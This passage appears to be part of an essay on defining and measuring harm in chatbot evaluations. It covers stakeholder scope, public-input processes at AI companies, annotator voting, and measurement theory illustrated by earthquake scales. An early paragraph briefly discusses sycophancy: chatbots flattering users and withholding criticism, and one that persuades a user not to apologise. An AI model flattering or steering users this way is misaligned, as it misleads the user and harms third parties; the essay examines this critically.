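Testers could adapt the Oakland method to chatbots by sending the same question with and without a detail about the user. For example, they could ask about flights as a wheelchair user and as someone who doesn't mention a disability, then count how often the replies in each set suggest that someone else should make the booking. A large difference would be a warning sign even if people disagreed about what respect requires.

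Not every difference would be disrespectful, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating people with different needs differently may be more respectful. For example, a wheelchair user may want to know about boarding ramps without having to ask. Disabled people are well placed to say which differences are considerate and which are patronising, so they could help most by sorting the differences before anyone counts them.

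Chatbot developers can also ask the recipient directly, which the Los Angeles annotators could not do. But users may be as generous as people in Schenectady were, and in the experiments on sycophancy, people rated flattering replies more highly. Flattery looks like appraisal respect, but a chatbot that withholds criticism the user is entitled to hear can fail to show recognition respect. Some philosophers think judging a person's conduct negatively can be more respectful than treating them as if they were not responsible for it.

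Testers would therefore learn more by asking both the user and an outsider to rate the same conversation and give their reasons. If a user gives a reply 5 for respect and a disabled annotator gives it 2 for assuming that the user needs a carer, the testers can show the user that reason and ask again. If the user then lowers the rating, they probably missed the slight at first, but they may instead explain that they do have a carer and had mentioned it earlier, which would correct the annotator's mistake.

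## Who counts as affected, and how their disagreements are combined

Testers who ask a user and a disabled annotator to rate the same conversation have decided whose views count, and have left out the user's carer and the airline's staff. They also need a rule for cases where the two raters still disagree. The choice of raters and the rule can each change a score as much as the definition of helpfulness, harm or respect can.

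### Being affected is not enough

The simplest rule is to include everyone the system affects. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test a version of this rule from value-sensitive design, a method for building technology around people's values. Under this version, anyone who uses a system or is affected by it is a stakeholder, and designers should value every stakeholder's perspective. The researchers apply it to software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend.

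The rule rightly counts the judges, but it also counts the owner of a for-profit prison, who would make more money if the software exaggerated the risk and judges sent more people to prison. Ajmani and colleagues think this shows that the rule is too broad. To show that it is also too narrow, they imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have elected to make their policies. It lives light years away and nothing on Earth can affect it, so under the rule it has no claim to be heard about the software, despite its elected role.

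One solution is to count only those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that this excludes the prison owner and includes the legislator, but both conclusions are open to question. If the prison company had paid for the software, it would have a contract and therefore a claim. Winning an election gives the legislator a right to decide, but it isn't obvious that the system therefore owes the legislator anything.

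Their other proposed fix comes from critical race theory. It keeps the broad rule but gives priority to people from marginalised groups, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority outranks the prison owner. The rule settles that case easily, but it helps less when the same person disagrees with a crime victim from the same minority.

The two characters have different reasons to be given a say. The prison owner has a stake in the software, and the legislator has a mandate from the public. Philosophers of measurement disagree about which reason should matter more.

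### Narrow and wide scope

Ohnesorge distinguishes two views of whose values a measure should reflect. Narrow scope means the people who use the measure and the people it describes, and wide scope means the general public. Alexandrova and Fabian favour narrow scope. They count people who foreseeably stand to gain or lose from the research as stakeholders, and they think elections and parliaments are badly suited to the detailed work of building a measure.

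Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic (2023), in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement*, give a stronger argument for narrow scope, because it concerns validity as well as legitimacy. They worked with Foundry, which provides health services to young people in British Columbia. Foundry wants its staff to build on young people's strengths, but the standard depression questionnaire it uses measures problems.

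Depression can mean having many symptoms, having severe ones or being unable to function, and each definition identifies different people. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues conclude that there is no value-free fact about how well a questionnaire measures depression. The people concerned are justified in doubting its results if it reflects values that conflict with theirs. This is a form of the constitutive argument, which is that people's values partly determine what the construct is.

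The values can also differ between people with the same injury. In an example that Rodriguez Duque and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a broken finger may matter far more to a professional violinist than to a philosopher. A measure that used the public's average view of broken fingers would be wrong for both.

But the argument shows only that someone's values are needed to complete the definition, and it would take a further step to show whose. The collaboration at Foundry was between philosophers, a health researcher and service providers, so young people's values may have reached it largely through staff.

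According to Ohnesorge, the philosopher Andrew Schroeder thinks scientists should use the values of a democratic society's public or its elected representatives, except for anti-democratic values such as racism. For example, he thinks measures of quality of life should be egalitarian because most citizens hold egalitarian views about health. He argues that scientists who fit their choices to particular groups risk losing the trust of everyone else.

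Wide scope is most convincing when a measure allocates something many people need. If a health service let each group of patients set the weight for its own illness, every group would have a reason to set it high, leaving less for patients with other illnesses. The public includes all of these groups. But someone has to decide which values are anti-democratic, and the public may have no considered view of what is being measured. Most people have probably never thought about whether it is demeaning to call a wheelchair user inspirational, for example.

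### A chatbot that affects people who never use it

A narrow scope suits a charity or a clinic, where the people who fill in the form are the people it describes. It is less clear who counts as affected when a harm score describes a chatbot. They could be users, the people users ask about, or people who lose work because of the chatbot. When a flattering chatbot persuades someone not to apologise after a quarrel, it affects the other person, who never sees the conversation.

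Users and non-users also differ in their concerns. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in the United States and found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Using AI may have reassured people, or people who were less worried may have been more likely to start using it. Either way, a panel of only users would probably give job losses less weight than the public would.

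A wide definition of who is affected includes people who don't use the system. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users operates in many countries, some of them not democracies, so there is no single democratic public whose values it could follow.

Who counts as affected can change which product is rated safer. In the earlier invented example, chatbot X gave two dangerous and seven demeaning replies and Y gave four and one, so X was safer only if a demeaning reply counted for less than a third of a dangerous one. Suppose one person in ten is disabled, disabled people count a demeaning reply as 0.8 of a dangerous one, and everyone else counts it as 0.2. The public average is 0.26, which gives X a harm score of 3.82 and Y a score of 4.26, so X is safer. Using only disabled people's figure, X scores 7.6 and Y scores 4.8, so Y is safer.

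A reasonable compromise is to ask disabled people which replies are demeaning, and to ask the wider public how much weight those replies should get relative to other harms, since the other harms fall on other people. This only partly protects the minority, because their definition hardly matters if the public sets that weight near zero. Publishing the number of demeaning replies separately would at least keep the minority's judgments visible.

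### How AI companies have consulted the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools couldn't balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

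Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposed rules. After moderators removed duplicates, abuse and rules the model couldn't follow, 275 statements remained. To choose among them, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second group that did.

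Suppose 80% of participants are in group A and 20% in group B. A rule that 90% of A and 30% of B support has 78% support overall, but its score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A rule that 70% of each group supports has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49. The method favours rules that both groups can accept, but it protects only groups that the software detects from their votes. Disabled people who vote like everyone else on most rules would have no group of their own, and the majority could outvote them on the one rule that concerns them.

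About half the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Participants also hadn't said which rules should take priority when two conflicted, so the model had to choose between them.

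OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom were in the United States. They ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

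This doesn't mean that 80% of people approved of the Model Spec, because participants didn't review the document. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the rules. Staff adopted some of the changes the survey suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. One change concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

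Anthropic's survey, published in June 2026, reached far more of the public, nearly 52,000 people, but had them choose from lists of hopes and fears that others had written. Anthropic's announcement links the results to its policy proposals and doesn't mention any change to its models. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. A company that followed these views might let outside experts define harm, so consulting more people doesn't necessarily lead to more public participation in defining it.

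The newest attempt, mostly from Google DeepMind, is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. Each of 746 participants helped divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion, by sending an agent to it, and by giving their views to a single AI model that made the decision. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and joining the discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But participants who joined the discussion talked to four AI agents playing other people, so the study didn't compare agents with a real public meeting. It also did not change any model's rules.

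### What a majority vote does to a minority view

Most datasets of harmful text combine annotators' labels by majority vote. Suppose one person in ten considers a remark harmful, and testers draw five annotators at random. A majority will flag the remark only if at least three of the five come from that tenth. The probability is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.0086,

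or just under 0.9%. A panel drawn entirely from that tenth will flag the remark every time. Hiring more annotators at random makes the minority view even less likely to win. With 15 of them, the chance of a majority is about 0.003%.

The tenth of annotators who objected could be the people the remark insults, who recognise a slur that others have never heard, or they could be people who object to any mention of religion. The votes look the same in both cases, so to judge whether the minority is right, testers need to know who these annotators are and why they objected.

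*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this problem in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators differed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator considered the post normal, so the dispute was about whether anything was wrong with it.

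A classifier trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on but only 58% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy of 69% doesn't show this gap. Muhumuza and colleagues then tried two alternatives. The first trained the classifier on the split itself, so that a vote of two to one became 67% and 33%, but this made no significant difference. The second learned to imitate 106 annotators separately and averaged their predictions. Its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 54.5%, but it was less confident when it was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive.

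These results are weaker evidence against majority voting than they may seem. If the majority's label counts as the right answer, a classifier that predicts the minority's label is wrong by definition, so a lower score on disputed posts is unsurprising. Averaging the predicted labels of the 106 imitated annotators also recombines their views at the last step.

Muhumuza and colleagues have better evidence that annotators were not just careless. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words behind each label they chose. On posts that split them between hateful and offensive, 58% of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted mostly the same words, so they had apparently noticed the same thing and judged it differently. But with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the study can't show that the outvoted annotators belonged to a minority or shared any values.

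### Group scores, juries and deliberation

Testers can also report each group's judgement separately. Another method is jury learning, introduced by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in 2022. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an example, and the model's user decides how much weight to give different kinds of people in the final judgement. Muhumuza and colleagues consider jury learning a natural method to test next, but the HateXplain dataset lacks the demographic information it requires.

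In a hypothetical population where one person in ten is disabled, 90% of disabled people and 20% of everyone else find a chatbot's reply demeaning.

| Method | Result for the same reply |
| --- | --- |
| Majority of five people drawn at random | Flagged 13% of the time |
| Separate group scores | 90% of disabled people object, and 20% of others |
| Jury of five with one disabled member | Flagged 17% of the time |
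| Jury of five with three disabled members | Flagged 82% of the time |

Majority voting takes little effort and is fair when everyone has an equal stake and annotators mostly differ through carelessness, but it works poorly when a remark affects one group far more than others. Reporting separate scores, as the Los Angeles respect model does, loses the least information but leaves the decision to whoever reads them. A jury produces a verdict and makes the value judgement explicit, because anyone can see that it has three disabled members and ask why. Including only one disabled member hardly changes the result, so a developer could advertise an inclusive jury that nearly always votes like a randomly chosen one.

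All these methods use people's first judgements unchanged. In deliberation, people explain their judgements and can change them. An outsider may learn why a word is insulting, and someone who objected to the word may learn that the user had asked for it. Deliberation is therefore better than the other methods for writing a definition, but far too slow for labelling thousands of replies.

The main weakness of discussion is that some people have more influence for reasons unrelated to their arguments. Anthis and colleagues note that critics have long said discussions favour people with status and confidence, and report a similar problem in 5,947 simulated discussions among AI agents. An agent moved the group's budget closer to the wishes of the person it represented if that person told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later and stating preferences as numbers also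 helped. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain influence over those who don't.

Agreement can also be superficial. When Anthis and colleagues asked language models simulating participants to write a policy in words, the models agreed at the first opportunity in all 1,000 discussions. They persistently disagreed only when they had to divide a fixed budget. Language models may be unusually agreeable, but people might also accept a sentence such as "avoid demeaning replies" and then disagree about how many points a demeaning reply should lose. A group defining harm should therefore agree on how much each harm counts, as well as how to describe it.

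### Who speaks for a community

Members of a group often disagree, but every method that gives a group its own score or jurors assumes that they share one view. Disabled annotators on the DisaBench project barely agreed about pity, and some Pakistanis wanted AI images to show more women in Western clothes while others objected. A developer could pick the members whose opinions suit it and present those opinions as the community's.

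Disagreement within a group doesn't make outsiders better judges, though. If disabled people are divided about whether a phrase is demeaning, testers can report that split as the accurate result. They can also look for the reasons behind it. For example, someone who recently became disabled may reject a phrase that others have used about themselves for years.

Relying on volunteers is another problem, because people who come forward may differ from those who don't. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined government consultations on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government had asked for responses. In Australia, individuals sent only 36% of the responses and companies sent 24%. Companies are presumably more likely to have staff whose job includes writing such responses.

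Random invitations can reduce self-selection bias. Tennison's *The thick and thin of public involvement* quotes an account by Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, of an assembly on fraudulent investment advertisements that used deepfakes. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages, and anyone could help to set the agenda online. They then invited 450 people who matched the population to deliberate in groups of ten. The final proposals had more than 85% support across party lines. Some self-selection remained because people could ignore the message, but the process didn't depend on who happened to hear about a consultation.

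How much it matters that a group is unrepresentative depends on what the group is asked to do. One blind person who reports that a chatbot told them to touch a hot pan has found a real harm, even if they are unusual in other ways. But that person can't say how common the problem is or how other blind people would weigh it against a privacy breach. Small groups of volunteers can therefore be good at finding what an evaluation leaves out, but testers need a representative sample to decide how much each problem should count.

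### The cost of labelling abuse

People from targeted groups who label abuse have to read a great deal of it. HateXplain needed more than 60,000 labels, many of them for slurs and threats. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that posts are about, but warn that repeated exposure is psychologically harmful. They want the work to be voluntary and properly paid, with clear warnings and mental health support. Branford and Kraft note that people who write and label test data often have low, unstable pay, work alone and suffer distress.

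Some members of these groups want the work, and excluding them for their own protection would be paternalistic. But testers can reduce the burden by asking them to spend less time labelling and more time discussing definitions. In the workshops on erasure, participants labelled only 40 short statements and spent the rest of the two hours on definitions. Once a group has explained what makes a remark demeaning, other annotators or a model can apply the explanation to most cases and return only the difficult ones to the group. This also gives the group more influence, since one sentence in a definition can affect thousands of labels. The approach works less well for insults that depend on tone or context, because a written rule may not capture them.

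### Consultation without power

A company can claim to have consulted the public even if it ignored what people said. *Lost in Translation* makes a similar criticism of governments in its subtitle, "Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI". Tennison calls involvement "thin" when an organisation extracts people's responses and remains free to disregard them. Thin involvement, such as a good poll, can correct a developer's assumption that everybody thinks like its own staff, but it gives respondents no control over the result.

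By this standard, OpenAI's survey was weak, because its staff decided which proposals to adopt and didn't check the final wording with participants. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. An internal review made sense because participants judged single replies and couldn't see, for example, whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. The Anthropic experiment gave participants somewhat more power. They wrote most of the rules, and their votes largely determined which were kept, although the researchers chose the formula and the cut-off.

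Both companies published their data, so outsiders can check how well the final rules match what people said. That makes it harder to misrepresent a consultation but doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. A stronger safeguard would be for the company to say in advance which decisions are open, give reasons for each proposal it rejects, and let participants withdraw their endorsement if they dislike the result. A developer unwilling to do this can still learn from a survey, but it shouldn't describe the resulting definition of harm as the public's.

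## Whether measures fitted to different groups can still be compared

If developers gave people real power to define harm, disabled users, teenagers and Muslims might each write a measure that suits their own group. But a regulator who wanted to know whether a chatbot treats teenagers worse than disabled users couldn't directly compare the two groups' scores, because they would be on different scales.

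Ohnesorge thinks the problem goes deeper, because fitting a measure to people's values may stop it from becoming a proper quantity at all.

### Ohnesorge's dilemma

Ohnesorge criticises the view, held by Alexandrova, Fabian and several others, that a measure is legitimate if its value judgements match those of stakeholders. Values differ between groups and change over time, so this view requires many versions of a measure, each of which has to work as a quantity. It therefore depends on the assumption that researchers can develop a successful quantity in many ways, one for each set of values. Ohnesorge calls this the "basic premise" and argues that nobody has shown it to be true. Physicists often needed decades or centuries to find even one way to develop a successful quantity.

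In Ohnesorge's sense, researchers have quantified something only if they have good reason to treat the differences between scores as real amounts. They have good reason with temperature, because the differences stay stable in controlled conditions and different instruments give consistent measurements of them. The Turn2us project stopped before it had a scale that could be tested this way.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

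1. Scientists should match the value judgements in a quantitative measure to stakeholders' values.
2. To quantify something, scientists have to change the meaning and scope of the everyday concept.
3. Often, the new concept can't serve the values that the old one served.
4. So, often, scientists should not quantify.

Ohnesorge doesn't expect readers to accept step 4, but argues that anyone who wants to keep quantifying has to give up step 1 or show that step 2 or 3 is wrong. The evidence for step 3 comes from the history of seismology.

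### How seismologists learned to measure earthquakes

In the nineteenth century, seismologists graded earthquakes by intensity, the strength of the shaking at a particular place, judged by its effects. By the end of the century, most of them used the ten-level Rossi–Forel scale. Its criteria ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic" and "great disaster". At level 5, for example, everyone generally felt the shock, furniture and beds moved, and some bells rang.

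Residents sent in reports, and seismologists used them to map earthquake intensity. The maps helped seismologists find faults and dangerous areas, and could guide building laws and where people should live. Ohnesorge considers this an excellent example of a measure that matched stakeholders' values, because it recorded events that people cared about and could check for themselves.

But nobody could add or subtract the levels. As Musson, Grünthal and Stucchi (2009) point out in *The comparison of macroseismic intensity scales*, Rossi–Forel jumps from moderate damage at level 9 to total ruin at level 10, so there is no reason to think this step is the same size as the one from 2 to 3. The signs also don't always rise together. People in a town with sturdy houses might panic even though no chimney fell, and the town would then get a higher level for panic than for damage. Charles Davison surveyed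 the rival scales and counted 27 in 1921 and 39 in 1933, with three to 12 levels each.

In 1935 Charles Richter published the first magnitude scale:

*M* = log<sub>10</sub>(*A*/*A*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *A* is the largest swing on a seismograph and *A*<sub>0</sub> is the swing that a standard earthquake would produce at the same distance. A swing 1,000 times the standard gives a magnitude of 3, and one 10,000 times the standard gives 4. Every step up the scale is therefore the same tenfold increase in the swing. At first the scale worked only in Southern California, up to about 600 kilometres from the earthquake. Richter and Beno Gutenberg extended it to the rest of the world by modelling how an earthquake's depth, the Earth's structure and the design of the instrument affect the reading.

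Keiiti Aki later linked the readings to what happens at the fault. An earthquake's moment is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by how far it slipped and by the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists using different instruments in different regions get consistent results, and they have used the scale to discover details of the Earth's interior.

An earthquake has one magnitude and one moment, but its intensity varies from place to place. Somebody deciding whether to strengthen a house needs to know how hard that street is likely to shake, which they can't learn from a single number for the whole earthquake. Seismologists studied intensity for about a century without turning it into a quantity. According to Ohnesorge, they then got a quantity by redefining an earthquake's size as a property of its source, which was of mostly theoretical interest, and by excluding the public from designing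 and testing the measure.

### Rankings, equal steps and averages

Intensity is an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are also equal, so the difference between 2°C and 3°C is the same as between 4°C and 5°C.

The distinction matters when someone takes an average. Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* gives an example using Mohs' scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. Suppose set A contains minerals ranked 3, 3 and 4, and set B contains minerals ranked 1, 3 and 5. Replacing each rank *x* with 2<sup>*x*</sup> keeps the minerals in the same order, so the new numbers represent the ranking just as well.

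| | Set A | Set B | Higher average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ranks | 3, 3, 4 (average 3.3) | 1, 3, 5 (average 3.0) | A |
| New numbers | 8, 8, 16 (average 10.7) | 2, 8, 32 (average 14.0) | B |

The ranks alone therefore can't show which set is harder on average. Many methodologists conclude that nobody should average ordinal scores, while some statisticians see no problem with it.

*Measured Inference* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) takes a position between the two. In a hypothetical example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7, and men average 3.2 while women average 2.1. If the difference is statistically significant, she can conclude that men and women answer differently. She needs further assumptions or more data to conclude that they differ in how satisfied they are or how likely they are to leave.

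Larroulet Philippi argues that a blanket ban on averages is too strict, because some comparisons come out the same however the levels are spaced. In an American survey, 4% of the highest income group and 13% of the lowest said they were "not very happy", while 41% and 68% said they were "fairly happy" or worse. The richer group is happier on average whatever numbers a researcher gives the three answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers. In other cases, a rough idea of the spacing is enough. Minerals ranked 1, 2, 3 and 8 are harder on average than minerals ranked 2, 2, 3 and 3 as long as the step from 1 to 2 is smaller than the distance from 3 to 8. Useful comparisons can therefore require much less than Ohnesorge's standard of quantification.

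### When the same score means different things

Even on a scale with equal steps, scores can be compared across groups only if the same score means the same thing in each group. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Suppose three groups of users rate how disrespectfully a chatbot treated them, and *d* is how disrespectful it really was.

| Group (invented figures) | How members arrive at a rating | Rating when *d* = 2 | Rating when *d* = 4 |
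| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 + *d* | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 + *d* | 5 | 7 |
| C | 1 + 0.5*d* | 2 | 3 |

When *d* is 2, the chatbot treats all three groups equally badly, but a tester who compared the ratings would think it treated group B worst. If the chatbot becomes more disrespectful and *d* rises to 4, group A's and group B's ratings both go up by two points, while group C's goes up by only one.

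Psychologists test for three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the construct in every group. Metric invariance means that answers also change by the same amount in every group when the construct changes, as they do in groups A and B. Scalar invariance means that people with the same level of the construct give the same answers regardless of group. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* explains this for life satisfaction. Researchers need scalar invariance before they can safely compare group averages.

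These tests check the questions against one another, so they can't detect a shift that affects every answer equally. If members of group B add two points to every answer, the data look the same as if the chatbot had actually treated group B worse. People who have come to expect disrespect could also take a point off every answer without the tests detecting it.

If each community writes its own questions, the measures fail at the configural level. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* concludes that researchers then can't compare scores across groups at all. This supports Ohnesorge's worry, but asking everyone the same questions doesn't guarantee comparability either. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* used the same scales with Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. The scales passed the configural and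 metric tests but failed the scalar one, so the researchers could compare how answers were related but had to be cautious about comparing averages. Applying one expert definition to everyone may therefore produce scores that look comparable but aren't.

### Whether earthquakes are a good model for harm

Seismologists could set panic and damage aside because the fault was still there to measure. Harm consists of effects on people, so setting those aside leaves nothing to measure. A tester who redefined harmfulness as a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of text might get a neater quantity, but would no longer be measuring harm. Ohnesorge could answer that harm may then not be quantifiable, and that people who promise legitimate numbers still have to show that it is. That seems fair, but step 3 claims that values and quantification often conflict, and one case is weak support for that.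 The history also doesn't show that public values held intensity back. The effects of shaking vary with soil and buildings, which would have caused trouble even for a scale that experts wrote alone.

One of Ohnesorge's examples of a value-laden choice seems to count against the argument. A government can attribute the carbon dioxide from making a television to the country that made it or the country that bought it, and the choice affects which country gets the blame. Both methods measure emissions in tonnes, so choices that suit different interests can each produce a quantity. Ohnesorge could reply that scientists already knew how to measure mass, and that the countries are only arguing over who is responsible for the emissions.

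Many AI scores are counts of replies. Testers already know how to count them, and each community can decide which kinds to count. The count is a valid quantity, but it is a mistake to treat it as an amount of harm, as if ten mild insults were ten times as bad as one.

Intensity scales also remain in use. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* that its scale has no mathematical basis but means more to non-scientists than magnitude does, because it refers to what people in a place experienced. The USGS website "Did You Feel It?" has collected more than six million reports from the public, according to the survey's *Developing and Implementing an International Macroseismic Scale (IMS)* (2023). For a 2020 earthquake in Puerto Rico, these reports and the seismic instruments showed similar shaking. Public reports are reliable up to about level 7 of 12,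 which covers more than 95% of observations. Assigning higher levels requires people who know how buildings are constructed.

Ohnesorge mentions this revival and would probably see it as support, since seismologists went back to intensity because magnitude didn't meet the public's needs, and intensity still isn't a quantity. Both points are correct, but they also make the dilemma less worrying, because seismologists now use one measure for theory and another for people who live near faults. AI evaluators could similarly use a technical measure of how often a model refuses requests alongside a measure of harm that affected people define.

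The objection doesn't favour experts over affected people either. Ohnesorge doubts that anyone has quantified wellbeing or mental health, including psychologists working alone. Expert-written AI scores have done no better, as the audits of safety benchmarks showed. Ohnesorge would probably agree, but might add that experts working alone are free to keep redefining a concept until it behaves like a quantity, as seismologists did. That freedom would be an advantage if developers had used it successfully, but they haven't, so for now letting affected people define harm doesn't sacrifice any existing quantity.

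Many decisions need only a ranking or a threshold. A buyer wants to know which of two chatbots is safer, and a regulator may want a limit that no product can exceed. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, uses intensity thresholds to decide which areas to alert. Ohnesorge has already conceded that there is no purely scientific reason to prefer a quantitative scale to a good qualitative record, and so could accept this approach. But evaluators who use only rankings or thresholds can't say that one model is twice as safe as another, and they have to be much more careful with averages.

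Ohnesorge still wants measures to be legitimate, and suggests that scientists could build a scale as they see fit if it serves stakeholders in the medium or long term. Ohnesorge hasn't worked this out in detail, and somebody would have to judge whether the scale had served stakeholders. If stakeholders make that judgement themselves, they would still have a say, but only after the measure had begun to affect them.

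### What a leaderboard's average assumes

Leaderboards often rank AI models by their average score across several tests. Averaging counts every point equally, whichever test it comes from and wherever it falls on that test's scale.

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and model P gives five mildly harmful replies while model Q gives one severely harmful reply. If a tester spaces four severity levels evenly, at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, P's total is about 1.7 and Q's is 1, so Q looks safer. The clinical experts who advised Yu and colleagues spaced four levels at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Those weights lower P's total to 0.5 and leave Q's at 1, so P looks safer.

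Larroulet Philippi's point about averages suggests a check. For each level of harm, testers can count the replies at or above that level. If one model's count is never higher than the other's, and is lower for at least one level, that model is safer whatever the spacing between levels. This check cannot rank P and Q, because P has more harmful replies in total and Q has more severe ones. A leaderboard should leave such pairs unranked or state which spacing it used.

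If each community had its own harm scale, testers could still rank models for each community and see whether a model was improving. If one model beat another on every community's scale, a buyer could safely prefer it without comparing the scales. But nobody could tell from the scores whether the model treated one community worse than another, which a regulator investigating discrimination needs to know. Developers could also advertise whichever scale made their product look best.

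### Three compromises

Seismologists are now trying to build roughly this kind of measure, with **a shared core and local additions**. European countries adopted a common intensity scale in 1998, which Wald, Loos and colleagues credit with overcoming differences between the earlier scales. The same shaking can wreck an old brick house and leave a modern one standing, so users of the European scale sort buildings by vulnerability before assessing the damage. But the scale was designed mainly for European buildings. USGS reports that a working group wants to add building types from the United States and New Zealand, and to document the process so other countries can follow it.

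The additions specify what counts as evidence of strong shaking in each country, while the levels stay the same everywhere. A harm scale could work similarly. "Likely to stop the user seeking help" could be one shared level, and each community could list the kinds of reply that have this effect on its members. A cold reply to a teenager and a patronising reply to a disabled user could then get the same score for different reasons.

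Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult because groups can't be compared on anything left out of it. An engineer can inspect a cracked wall in either country, but checking that two communities mean the same thing by "likely to stop the user seeking help" is much harder. Testers would need to check the core for measurement invariance, while allowing for what those tests miss.

**Separate scores side by side**, as in the Los Angeles respect model, don't need a common core. They suit a buyer who mostly serves one community, but somebody choosing a chatbot for a whole country may average them anyway. They can also become confusing. Several incompatible earthquake intensity scales have been called "Modified Mercalli", and Musson and colleagues complain that it is often hard to tell which one a paper used. Each harm score would therefore need a label showing who defined harm and which version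 of the definition the testers applied.

An evaluation is easier to repeat, and its scoring more consistent, when community members help define the measure and a single automated instrument then applies it. The community rubrics for images of cultural objects worked this way. Musson and colleagues say that seismologists using the same scale generally differ more from one another than a single seismologist does when using two closely related scales. If the same is true of annotators, standardising how they apply a definition may make scores more comparable than getting every group to agree on its wording.

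Until 1996, level 5 on Japan's earthquake intensity scale marked the edge of the area where people had observed damage to property. The Japanese authorities now calculate intensity from instrument readings, so level 5 means only that the ground moved enough for damage to houses to be expected. Musson and colleagues point out that it no longer shows whether any damage occurred.

A judge model's harm score would have the same limitation. It would count the replies that fit a definition people once agreed on, even if users had since stopped minding some of those replies or begun to find others hurtful. The judge might also apply the definition more accurately to one group's conversations than to another's. Testers could check for both problems by regularly asking members of each group to rate a sample of new replies without seeing the judge's scores, and publishing how often their ratings differed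 from the judge's.
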